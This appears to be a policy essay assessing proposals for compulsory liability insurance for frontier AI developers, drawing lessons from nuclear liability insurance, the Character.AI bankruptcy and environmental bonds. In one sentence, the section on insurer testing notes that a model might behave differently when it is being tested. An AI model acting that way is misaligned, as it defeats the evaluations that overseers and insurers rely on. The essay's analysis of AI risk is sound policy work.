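Frontier developers are racing for a market that Trout thinks could be worth trillions of dollars, with most of it going to the winner. A lower premium is unlikely to make a developer delay a release. Requiring testing before release as a condition of cover might, if every serious competitor had to meet the same requirement, because the developer could then test its model without falling behind. If some competitors don't need the insurance, the pressure to skip testing returns.

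Safety research poses a different problem because competitors can use the results. Suppose a $50 million project would reduce expected harm by $20 million at each of five developers. The project is worth $100 million in total, but no single developer would pay for it. Trout believes this leads to chronic underinvestment. That is plausible, though some safety research also makes a model more reliable and easier to sell, which gives developers a commercial reason to fund it.

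Developers also share a reputation. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the public turned against the whole industry, not just the plant's owner. A similar AI accident could hurt every developer, but each would prefer the others to pay for preventing it.

The developer most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. An insurer with its own money at stake can correct this by giving a second opinion on the risk. But insurers can make the same error, and the one that most underestimates the danger will offer the lowest premium and win the client.

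### Why the type of insurer matters

Because of these problems, Trout favours a single specialist insurer for the major developers, ideally a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders. If five insurers each covered one of the five developers, none would fund the $50 million project either. One insurer covering all five would save $100 million in claims, so it would fund the project. A sole insurer also has no rivals to undercut it, and a developer that dislikes its conditions can't leave for a laxer one. A specialist can afford to hire experts on frontier models, while a general insurer with one AI client may not bother.

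In a mutual, each developer would help pay for the others' accidents and so would want them to be careful. No single member would control the board. Trout contrasts this with a captive, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures, which isn't independent enough to restrain its owner and does nothing to coordinate the industry.

Members of a mutual insurer all want to avoid claims, but they also want to avoid expensive safeguards, and could vote against one they all disliked. A mutual can also be judgment-proof. If it has $5 billion, it loses no more from a $500 billion disaster than from a $5 billion one. The case for a mutual is therefore stronger for accidents that would cost it a lot than for those that would bankrupt it.

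Any insurer would still have to tell a careful developer from a careless one. Trout argues that this is easier than it was for early nuclear power, because insurers can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails, and nobody could do that with a reactor. Such testing should work fairly well for misuse, where a tester can try the same tricks as a criminal, but it works less well if a model behaves differently when tested. Trout worries more about the speed of change, since a safeguard an insurer has learned to trust may not work on next year's model.

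### Can developers pay?

As a rough estimate, suppose commercial insurers could provide at most $20 billion of cover for one developer. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, ended 2024 with about $325 billion more in assets than it owed. It could pay for a $20 billion accident itself, assuming a court could reach the parent company's money. Compulsory insurance would therefore do little to increase Alphabet's financial incentive to avoid such an accident, and could reduce it if the premium didn't depend on how careful the company was. The case for requiring such a company to buy insurance has to rest on the AI race, overconfidence and the other distortions.

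The judgment-proof argument for a mandate is strongest when a developer's own assets are small compared with the required cover. For a developer with $200 million, $20 billion of cover would make a hundred times as much money available to pay claims.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic could pay for a serious accident. Investors have valued each at hundreds of billions of dollars, but much of that value rests on expected future profits, and a developer would have to sell shares or borrow against it to pay victims. An accident bad enough to create huge debts would probably also scare off investors and customers. Trout similarly warns that a collapse in investor confidence could leave AI companies unable to pay.

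The size of the accident matters as much as the size of the company. Trout puts the worldwide cost of NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack, at roughly $10 billion, which a $20 billion policy would cover. He puts the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at roughly $16 trillion. Every developer is judgment-proof against a loss that large, and the same policy would cover only about an eighth of one percent of it.

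### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI is much smaller than the frontier developers, but its bankruptcy shows how a company's ability to pay can disappear. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023, and it filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, while still facing suits over harm to children. The company partly blamed its legal costs, but Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that by the company's own account the business was unsustainable even without them.

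Character.ai had $59.4 million in cash around the time it filed for bankruptcy, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*. An auction in December added somewhat less. The winning bid for the app, brand and models was over $32 million, and Disney will pay $20 million for a licence and some other assets, according to the company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business...* (2026).

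That makes roughly $100 million at most, before the costs of running the app and the bankruptcy. People with injury claims are normally paid after those costs and any secured lenders, and share what is left with the other ordinary creditors. Nobody yet knows how much they will get. Families who settled in January may be better placed, because Google was also a party to the settlement and can afford to pay.

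The claimants probably can't pursue the app's new owner. The company asked to sell its assets free of all claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*). In November, the buyer signed a contract, at an earlier price of $10 million, that required a court finding that the buyer is not liable for users' interactions with the app before the sale (Rijo 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The court scheduled a hearing on the sales for December 7 and 8.

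People who were harmed but have not sued could do worse still. The company says its 163 million users are not creditors, so it planned to tell them about the bankruptcy case through blog posts and links in the app instead of by mail (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*). A parent who had deleted the app from a child's phone might never hear about the deadline for claims.

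The lawsuits also seem to have reduced the money available to pay claims. The company's banker said that litigation and regulatory trouble had deterred bidders, and an earlier search among 28 potential buyers produced one unusable offer (Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*).

None of this is good evidence that a lack of assets made Character.AI careless. It had raised $150 million by 2023, and its owners had a valuable company to lose. But a company can have money when it causes harm and very little left by the time its victims reach court. An insurer that had agreed in 2023 to cover that year's injuries would still owe the money today, and would have had a reason in 2023 to ask about the company's safeguards for children.

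## What did nuclear liability insurance achieve?

Operators of American nuclear plants have had to carry liability insurance since 1957, so there is a long record of compulsory cover for rare disasters. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* treats that record as a successful precedent for AI. The insurance has kept money ready for victims. It is harder to tell whether insurers also made reactors safer, because they worked alongside a large public regulator and, after 1979, an inspection body that the operators set up.

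### Why the industry needed a law

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. Utilities soon asked insurers for liability policies with limits of $50 million to $100 million, when $5 million was a large policy. *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard* contains a guess that all insurers in America and abroad could then have offered one client about $20 million at most. Insurers had no record of reactor accidents on which to base prices, and a single accident might produce claims far above anything they had paid. Utilities could burn coal instead, so they had little reason to risk the whole company on a reactor.

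Insurers responded by forming pools, in which many companies each took a small share of every policy. Together they could offer $60 million in cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry this private cover, promised up to $500 million more from the government, and capped total liability for an accident at the sum of the two. According to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Congress wanted money to be available to the public after an accident and wanted to remove a barrier to private investment. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's $500 million with payments from the industry.

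### Who would pay today

The current amounts come from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*:

1. Each reactor site must have $500 million of private liability insurance. In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million a year.
2. If the damage exceeds $500 million, every operator in the country pays a share of the excess, up to about $158 million for each reactor it owns. With 95 reactors in the scheme, these "retrospective premiums" could raise about $15 billion.
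3. If a court finds that claims may exceed that amount too, operators can owe up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million per reactor.
4. Above this total of roughly $16.3 billion, the law protects the companies from further claims. Congress must then consider whether to provide more relief, but it has not promised any particular sum.

Operators would pay the $15 billion in yearly instalments after an accident, not from an existing fund. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the second layer as industry self-insurance and notes that operators pay equally for every large reactor, including the one that failed. After a $10 billion accident, the insurers would pay $500 million and operators would owe $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. A company whose only reactor caused the accident would owe the same as any other company with one reactor.

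The law also channels liability to the operator. If a badly made valve causes a release of radiation, its manufacturer may be legally to blame, but the operator's policy and the retrospective premiums cover what the manufacturer owes. Victims therefore don't have to work out whether the utility, the reactor's designer or a parts supplier has the money to pay them. Insurers also don't have to sell each company a separate policy against the same accident, so they can put everything they are willing to risk into one policy. The drawback is that the valve maker has less financial reason to avoid mistakes.

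Ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so a family whose house is contaminated by one can't claim on its home insurance and has to rely on the nuclear scheme.

### The inspectors

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies, is the only seller of nuclear liability insurance in the United States. One of its staff explains in WTW's *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026) that it insures everything from uranium enrichment to waste burial. ANI's engineers inspect the plants, recommend changes and give each site an engineering rating, which can add a surcharge to the site's premium.

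Inspectors decide what to examine partly based on which claims the pool expects. Writing for ANI a year after the Three Mile Island accident, Forbes (1980) explained that the insurance was originally meant for major accidents, but claims over workers' routine exposure to radiation were becoming a more realistic source of loss. The inspections therefore paid particular attention to radiation protection inside the plants, which helps workers but is only loosely related to preventing a meltdown.

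The premium has also depended a good deal on factors that a utility can't change by being more careful once it has built the plant. Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, found that premiums for single-reactor sites ranged from $273,000 to $750,000 a year. They attributed most of the variation to the reactor's size and to how many people and how much property were nearby. This pricing is sensible because an accident near a city would cost the pool more.

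Operators insure their own plants through a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring cover for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor, because it feared that an operator might be unable to pay. The minimum is now $1.06 billion per site, and only NEIL provides it. So NEIL could lose twice as much as ANI if a core melted, even if very little radiation escaped. NEIL has its own loss-prevention engineers. If it runs short, it can demand ten times a member's annual premium, so each member has some reason to care how the others run their reactors. According to the insurance rating agency AM Best, NEIL has never had to do this.

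NEIL requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities founded after Three Mile Island. INPO evaluates plants using teams that include experienced staff from other utilities, and reports the results privately to the companies' chief executives. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's influence to the executives' involvement and harsh criticism from peers, rather than to fines or publicity. INPO occasionally goes further. In one case, after a utility's managers ignored warnings, INPO raised them with the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

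INPO belongs to the plant owners, though it is sometimes counted as part of the insurance system. Jack Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, estimates that a plant pays about as much in INPO dues as it does for liability insurance. He thinks INPO has become bloated and obsessed with paperwork because it has no competitors and no reason to weigh costs.

### Do the ratings track safety?

The best evidence comes from the researcher John Gudgel, who found, according to Trout, that ANI's engineering ratings correlate with the NRC's reports on the plants and with a normally private safety index compiled by INPO. In a later article, *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (2023), Gudgel also found a relationship between safety measures and the premiums for both liability and property cover.

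American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) could apparently tell careful clients from careless ones, which answers the doubt that AI insurers would never learn to do so. But ANI's *Engineering for Safety* describes its inspections as a supplement to those of the NRC and INPO, and says the three keep in touch to avoid duplicating work. Some of the correlation may exist because ANI's engineers had heard the other inspectors' opinions.

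A correlation also can't show that the surcharge changed anyone's behaviour, and the sums involved make that doubtful. If a poor rating added 20% to the average premium of $1.1 million, the operator would pay an extra $220,000 a year. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour takes in about $960,000 a day, so the surcharge would equal less than six hours of revenue. A fault that shut the plant for a week would cost the operator far more, about $6.7 million in lost revenue.

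### One accident in 400 reactor-years

As evidence of insurers' good judgement, Trout compares two estimates of nuclear risk and concludes that the insurers' was closer to the truth. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, a government-sponsored project, put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The premiums insurers charged in 1981 implied a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years.

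The 1-in-400 figure comes from Chernick and colleagues, who were trying to price a new kind of nuclear insurance and wanted to know what the existing insurers believed. In principle the method is simple. If an insurer would pay $100 million after an accident and charges $1 million a year for that risk alone, it will break even if the accident happens once in a hundred years. Real premiums also pay for other things, so Chernick and colleagues used this formula:

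P = R × F × (1 − N) ÷ (S × A)

P is the yearly probability of a major accident and R is the premium. N is the share of the premium spent on expenses, F is the share of expected claims that comes from major accidents, and S is what an average major accident would cost the insurer. A adjusts for items such as interest earned on premiums and refunds to clients.

The average premium for ANI's liability cover was $380,000. After deducting 30% for expenses, $266,000 remained, of which 99%, or about $263,000, was for major accidents. Chernick and colleagues assumed that a major accident would cost the pool between $73 million and $93 million on average. Dividing $263,000 by those amounts gives a probability of a major accident between 1 in 277 and 1 in 353, before adjusting for interest and refunds. They made similar calculations for ANI's property insurance and settled on roughly 1 in 400 for the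 two together, with extremes of 1 in 200 and 1 in 750.

Trout's argument relies on premiums from 1981, which is a problem because the accident at Three Mile Island had already happened. Chernick and colleagues counted 517 reactor-years of American experience with the standard type of reactor, and one accident bad enough to close a plant for good. That record alone gives a rate of about 1 in 500 per reactor-year, which is not far from what the premiums implied. Premiums from before 1979 would be better evidence of foresight. Herbert Denenberg used the pre-1979 rate for the last million dollars of cover to estimate 1 in 1,700 in 1973. Chernick and colleagues doubted his method, since utilities had to buy all the cover available and the price of the last million may have meant little to the insurer. If his figure is roughly right, the insurers were still much more pessimistic than the government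 study, which gave a range of 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000.

The two estimates also describe different events. The Reactor Safety Study estimated how often a core would melt, and predicted that most meltdowns would do less than $1 million of damage to other people's property. The liability insurers also had to pay for evacuations and lost business, even if hardly any radiation escaped. The Three Mile Island accident, for example, was a large loss for the insurers but a small one by the study's measure.

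Premiums also include expenses and safety margins, which can make the risk they imply look higher than the insurer believes it is. If an insurer charges five times what it expects to pay, because it has little data and fears a mistake, a premium that seems to imply 1 in 400 reflects a belief of 1 in 2,000. Chernick and colleagues found no obvious reason for a large margin. For a group of American property and liability insurers covered by an investment survey, the worst possible loss from one accident in 1980, after reinsurance abroad, was about 4% of that year's profits. None of the pool members they sampled seemed likely to lose more than 10% of its own profits. But they couldn't measure any margin that did exist, and assumed there was none beyond the 30% for expenses. That allowance was itself generous, because it included 10% for profit, contingencies and catastrophes. An early rating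 plan described in *Nuclear Property Insurance* likewise set aside about a third of the premium for expenses, profit and contingencies.

Refunds also inflate the premium. After ten years, ANI returned whatever it had not needed for claims, so utilities were partly paying a deposit. At 1980 interest rates, a dollar refunded ten years later was worth 34 cents, so even a certain refund would lower the implied probability by only about a third. Refunds and expenses can't explain a fifty-fold gap between the two estimates. A large charge for uncertainty might explain a good part of it, and ANI could have collected one because it was a monopoly selling a compulsory product.

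Three Mile Island is better evidence against the government's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, the chance of an accident in the first 517 reactor-years was only about 1 in 40. But with about 95 reactors, a rate of 1 in 400 would mean a serious accident about every four years. The United States has had none on the scale of Three Mile Island since 1979, so either the plants became much safer or the rate was never that high.

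Trout cites a 1992 NRC staff report for the claim that history favoured the insurers. *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor 1992) does not, however, compare anything with insurers' estimates. The staff estimated how likely each near-accident had been to end in core damage, and found that the probability of core damage fell substantially from the 1970s to the 1980s. They trusted this trend much more than the level, which they said was very uncertain. Experts had already disagreed about the level. A letter in the files of the NRC (1983) records INPO's view that an earlier estimate of this kind was thirty times too high. INPO reached this figure by adding reactor-years up to 1982 without adding any near-accidents from 1979 to 1982, and by assuming that repairs made since the accidents had worked.

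Insurers did not set premiums as though they trusted the official estimate, and the 1973 figure suggests they were already cautious before the accident. However, the premiums are not evidence that anyone had measured the danger correctly.

### Three Mile Island

The only large test of the American scheme is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. The insurers had $140 million of liability cover, and they were ready to pay people by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. Adjusters gave families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they didn't spend. Some did, returning a combined total of several thousand dollars. The insurers also compensated more than 600 people and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over the area's economic losses.

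The last lawsuit ended in 2003. By then the insurers had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the private cover, so other operators never had to contribute. The early payments were generous and came sooner than most tort plaintiffs are paid. They were also small, because little radiation reached the public.

Chernick and colleagues recorded that the owners' property cover was due to pay its full $300 million for damage to the plant itself, over four times the eventual liability bill. An operator has a strong financial reason to avoid even a meltdown that hurts nobody outside the plant, because it would lose the reactor. AI developers may not have an equivalent reason, because a model that has helped someone attack a hospital still works afterwards.

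### Fukushima

Japan's liability law before 2011 was stricter on paper. It made the operator liable without limit, but required financial security of only ¥120 billion per plant. In 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi. The Japanese government has estimated the total cost at more than ¥20 trillion, including compensation, decontamination and dismantling the reactors. That is over 160 times the required security and about eight times the net assets of the operator, TEPCO, which were roughly ¥2.5 trillion before the accident.

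TEPCO survived because the government supported it. Earth Track, which studies energy subsidies, calculates that TEPCO's benefit from the capital Japan provided exceeds the whole American insurance pool every 1.5 to 4 years. As one would expect of a judgment-proof firm, unlimited liability did not make TEPCO able to pay, and it evidently did not make the company careful enough about tsunamis.

Even at ¥150 to the dollar, ¥20 trillion is more than $130 billion, about eight times the $16.3 billion that the American layers could raise. Some of the ¥20 trillion is the cost of dismantling the plant, which the American liability scheme doesn't cover. But a comparable release near an American city could easily exhaust the American layers, and the victims would then depend on Congress.

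### Is the cap a subsidy?

Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S.* (2016) argues that the Price-Anderson Act's liability cap leaves the public bearing much of the risk, and that pooling the rest gives an operator no reason to consider the particular hazards of its own site. The economist Anthony Heyes similarly writes that the Act has largely removed individual operators' liability for damage beyond the plant.

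The size of the subsidy depends on the chance of an accident whose damage exceeds the cap. Suppose such an accident would cause $100 billion of damage above the cap. If its chance is 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the operator avoids an expected cost of $5 million a year, more than four times the average liability premium. If the chance is 1 in a million, the operator avoids only $100,000. Nobody knows the chance, so published estimates of the subsidy vary widely. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million a year for each reactor. Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes later corrected the method and got about $2.3 million, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008. If uncovered damage is $100 billion, the highest estimate implies one such accident in 4,500 reactor-years and the lowest implies one in 170,000.

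The critics are complaining about damage above $16.3 billion, which the industry's usual reply does not address. The industry says that private companies pay for all of the protection, which is true up to that amount. The American Nuclear Society stresses that the first layer is private insurance and that the reactor owners fund the second.

Trout's better reply is that a utility without a cap would still be unable to pay $100 billion, because its liability is limited in practice by what it owns. A cap set well above the company's assets, with compulsory cover up to that cap, makes more money available than unlimited liability would. Fukushima supports this argument. But his reply doesn't address Legal Planet's objection to pooling. In the $10 billion accident described above, the company that caused the damage pays about 1% of it, the same share as the owners of each other reactor.

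Aashish Reddy argues in an essay on lessons for AI that shared payments gave every operator a stake in every other operator's safety, and that INPO emerged partly for this reason. The payments don't fully explain INPO, because Congress created them in 1975 and the utilities founded INPO only after Three Mile Island, an accident for which none of them had to pay. The utilities had more to fear from the public and the regulator than from the payments. The head of the industry's lobbying group told Claims Journal that INPO helps ensure no operator does anything that would "hurt the industry as a whole."

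### Who made the plants safer?

American reactors improved after Three Mile Island, running about 60% of the time in the year after the accident and over 90% of the time by the late 2000s. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell to an average of about 1.6 per reactor in 1990, close to the industry's goal of 1.5. Owners would have wanted both changes anyway, because a reactor that keeps running earns more.

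The NRC's staff credited the agency itself with most of the fall in near-accidents. After 1979 the NRC required better backup systems for supplying cooling water, which made those systems 5 to 100 times more reliable. It also required emergency power for equipment that stops coolant leaking from the pumps, clearer control rooms, and emergency procedures that operators could follow before they knew what had gone wrong. Taylor's report also praises INPO for spreading good practice and tracking shutdowns, but says the shares of credit due to the NRC, INPO and the utilities "cannot be measured."

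The report doesn't mention insurers. The NRC was judging its own work and might have overlooked theirs. But every improvement the report describes came from a public rule or an industry programme, and nobody has produced a similar list of improvements that came from ANI.

The NRC's much greater resources support the same conclusion. In 2024 the NRC had nearly 3,000 staff and a budget of more than $900 million. It keeps inspectors permanently at the plants and can order a reactor to shut down. ANI collects about $80 million a year in premiums, an average of $1.5 million for each of about 54 sites, and has to pay both claims and its engineers from that money.

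The law requires the NRC to recover most of its budget through fees rather than taxes. In 2024, operators paid an annual fee of a little over $5 million for each operating reactor, plus hourly charges for inspections and licence reviews. They pay much more for public oversight than for liability insurance. A legislature that wants an industry to fund its own oversight can charge it a fee without involving insurers.

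Soon after Three Mile Island, Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety* called for Congress to abolish the NRC, repeal Price-Anderson, and leave safety standards to a private body answering to insurers. It presented INPO, then new and with an $11 million budget, as the prototype. Congress kept the NRC, so there is no record of nuclear insurers regulating safety without it. ANI probably added a second set of inspectors with a different reason to inspect, and a rough price for each plant's risk.

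### The comparison with AI

Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in several ways that matter for insurance. In both industries, a few companies could cause rare accidents that cost more than the companies own, the victims would mostly be third parties, and one company's accident could turn the public against all of them. These similarities have inspired proposals for a Price-Anderson Act for AI.

But the nuclear industry started from a different position than AI. Utilities would not build reactors until someone covered the liability, so Congress could attach conditions to its help, whereas AI developers did not wait for such cover. A reactor's owner also needs insurance to keep its licence, while frontier developers can train and sell models without proving that they could pay for an accident.

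The retrospective payments would be hard to copy for AI because they spread a large bill over 95 reactors. If five AI developers each owed $158 million after a disaster, they would raise $790 million. To raise $15 billion, each would have to owe $3 billion, probably just as the disaster was scaring off its investors. Utilities can pay more reliably because people keep buying electricity after an accident in another state.

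INPO would also be harder to reproduce. When it began, most American utilities had a local monopoly, so a company lost nothing by telling another how to prevent a breakdown. Frontier developers compete for the same customers. They could still share some safety information, but they have a reason to withhold detailed accounts of how a model failed, because these might help a rival.

Victims of a nuclear accident know which plant released the radiation, though they may struggle to prove that it caused a particular cancer. Victims of an AI-assisted attack may not know that a model was involved. Reddy suggests that the law would have to let courts presume causation in some cases and require records that let investigators reconstruct what happened.

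Reddy also thinks nuclear insurers had an easier technical problem, because reactor designs were fairly stable and past incidents helped them calibrate their models. Frontier models change much faster, and there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. The faster pace of change is a real difference, but insurers in 1957 had no reactor accidents to learn from either, and they sold policies anyway. They pooled the risk, limited their potential losses to $60 million, and left the rest to the government. Since then they have passed less of the risk to reinsurers, which suggests growing confidence in their own judgement. But Trout notes that their maximum coverage has hardly risen in nearly seventy years, after adjusting for inflation.

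## What did environmental insurance achieve?

Nuclear accidents are too rare to measure how many insurers prevented, but underground fuel tanks leak often. Because American states have insured these tanks in different ways, researchers could compare private insurance with public funds that charged everyone the same, and they found fewer leaks under private insurance. But pollution insurance has also worked badly where the required cover was small, and for a while insurers tried to stop selling it.

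### Fuel tanks in three states

Until about 1990, nearly all American petrol stations kept their fuel in bare steel tanks, which rust. A small leak typically cost $60,000 to $100,000 to clean up in the early 1990s, and a big one could cost more than the station would ever earn. Federal regulations issued in 1988 therefore required tank owners to prove they could pay for the harm a leak caused, a requirement known as a financial responsibility rule. Owners had to carry at least $1 million of insurance per leak or join a state fund offering similar cover.

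Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds. An owner typically paid $100 a year per tank, whatever the tank's age or condition, and a fuel tax of about a cent a gallon supplied most of the money. By the mid-1990s, claims had made the Michigan and Illinois funds insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance.

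Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, used this split to test whether private insurance reduced leaks. They had state records for about 236,000 tanks and left out 1995, the year of the change.

| State | Cover after mid-1995 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 |
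| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 |
| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's original rate. Across Michigan's roughly 26,000 sites, that is about 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. Cleanup cost $125,000 per leak on average, so avoiding these leaks saved about $400 million.

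Owners responded because riskier tanks cost more to insure. In 2004 one large insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A station with three 25-year-old tanks would save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them now instead of next year, while Yin and colleagues estimate that bringing a $100,000 replacement forward by a year would cost about $2,700. Under a state fund, the owner would save nothing by replacing the tanks early.

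About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open, and the rest came from closures. The stations that closed in Michigan had been leakier, though the state didn't lose a larger share of its stations than Illinois did.

Hiding leaks to keep premiums down was risky for Michigan's owners. Federal law set a penalty of $11,000 a day for failing to report a suspected leak, anyone buying a station would normally test the soil, and the state required an inspection whenever an owner removed a tank.

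The size of the effect is less certain. Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its leak rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.5 per 100 sites instead of 2.56. By that measure, private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks, not 3,200. Michigan was also the only state in the comparison that switched to private insurance, so some other change there could account for part of the difference. Nine more states later closed their funds, and Yin and colleagues said repeating the study in those states would be the best check.

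A companion article, *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011), argues that insurance can work for fuel tanks where fines and safety mandates don't, because small firms escape fines through bankruptcy and ignore the mandates. In Michigan, insurance supplemented public rules. The government required owners to buy insurance and report leaks, and it set the technical standard for a safe tank. Insurers often refused to cover tanks that fell short of that standard years before the law required old tanks to meet it.

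### Bonds for Texas oil wells

An oil producer is supposed to seal a well with cement once the well stops producing, because an open well can contaminate groundwater. Sealing a well earns nothing, so a small producer could go out of business instead and leave the state with an "orphan well". In June 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every producer to post a bond. Most bought a surety bond, under which an insurer promises to pay the state if the producer doesn't. Unlike a liability insurer, the bond's issuer then tries to recover the money from the producer, which reduces moral hazard.

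The bond was $2 per foot of well, or a flat $25,000 for up to ten wells, $50,000 for up to 99 and $250,000 for 100 or more. Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, reports that insurers typically charged 1% to 2.5% of the bond a year, but could charge more than 10% to 15% if a producer had weak finances or a poor safety record. On a $25,000 bond, a 2% rate comes to $500 a year and a 15% rate to $3,750. The higher price was a serious expense for the smallest fifth of producers, which each took in less than about $27,000 a year.

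Each producer had to comply when it renewed its annual licence between March 2002 and February 2003. Renewal dates depended on when a firm had first registered, which had little to do with how well it was run. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) could therefore compare firms that had reached their renewal date with similar firms that had not.

Many small producers left the industry. In Boomhower's *Online Appendix*, the share of established firms leaving rose from 9.2% in 2001 to 14.9% in the year of the change. It rose from 16.5% to 28.3% among the smallest fifth and hardly changed among the largest fifth. The smallest 80% of firms that stayed cut their output by about 5%. Most of the lost production went to larger firms with better environmental records. The firms that left had broken environmental rules about 42% more often per well than those that stayed.

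The environmental record also improved. The number of orphan wells left by departing firms fell from about 16 a month to about three, and violations of water protection rules fell by about 23%. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that the improvement was among small drillers, while large ones showed no meaningful change. This is what one would expect if the small drillers had previously counted on bankruptcy.

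The evidence that the bonds drove firms out is very strong, because departures jumped when the rule took effect and dropped back a year later. The environmental evidence is weaker, because it mostly compares Texas before and after the law. Blowouts, in which a driller loses control of the pressure in a well, fell by 69%, which seems a lot for a bond that cost a safe producer a few hundred dollars a year. When Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall was 51%, with a margin of error from about 5% to more than 95%.

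The bonds were also far too small to pay for the damage. A producer with 99 wells could cover them all with a $50,000 bond, or about $500 per well. Texas still sets bonds at $2 per foot, but Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* reports that by 2024 the state regulator put the average cost of plugging a well at about $16 per foot. A 3,300-foot well would have a $6,600 bond but cost about $53,000 to plug. The state now has a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026).

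Low requirements are common. GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2019 that 84% of the bonds it could link to wells on federal land were probably too low to cover restoring the sites. In 2013, an oil train exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people. The railway had $25 million of liability cover against damage of about $200 million, and it went bankrupt. Some legislatures have fixed this. Utah now requires larger bonds from companies with more wells at risk of abandonment, according to EDF's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026).

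Even flawed rules seem to be better than none. Boyd (2001) reviewed American financial responsibility rules in *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations* and found plenty to improve, but concluded that they significantly strengthened both deterrence and the recovery of cleanup costs. In Texas, likewise, a bond too small to pay for plugging the well still drove out some of the worst operators.

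### Moving the danger to smaller firms

Greater liability can also change who does the dangerous work. A large chemical company that exposes its own workers to a carcinogen may owe them large damages thirty years later. If it hires a small contractor to do the same work, the contractor may have closed by the time anyone falls ill.

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied how many small firms entered American industries between 1967 and 1980. Liability for slow-acting workplace hazards grew in the early 1970s, and they linked this growth to more small corporations entering the risky sectors. They concluded that large firms were probably shedding hazardous tasks to protect their assets.

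Small firms might have entered these industries for other reasons, however. If liability raises big companies' costs and therefore their prices, a newcomer may see an opening even if it intends to pay its debts. Alberini and Austin, in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, later studied state laws that made polluters strictly liable for toxic releases. They found fewer and less severe releases under these laws once they allowed for the possibility that a state's pollution record affects which laws it adopts. Small firms may have specialised in the riskier processes, but there were not necessarily more small firms.

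More recent evidence comes from oil wells, which researchers can track from one owner to the next. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-earning wells often change owners and are especially likely to go to firms with lower revenue. After a sale, a well produces about as much as similar wells but is less likely to be plugged. Plugging a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, so the seller can save a lot by passing the obligation on.

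A frontier developer could do something similar by licensing its model to a poorly funded start-up for the riskiest uses. An insurance requirement that exempted small companies would encourage this.

### Compulsory pollution insurance in China

China began trying out pollution liability insurance in 2007. In 2013, the government told provinces to start making it compulsory in high-risk industries, such as those handling heavy metals. Economists disagree on whether the insured firms then polluted less or more.

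Researchers can easily conclude that the insurance reduced pollution or that it did not, depending on what they compare. Officials steered the most hazardous firms into the scheme, so insured firms may pollute more than uninsured ones even if the insurance did no harm. Comparing provinces before and after they joined avoids that problem. But a province that joined early may also have been tightening its other pollution rules, and researchers would then credit the insurance with the effects of those rules.

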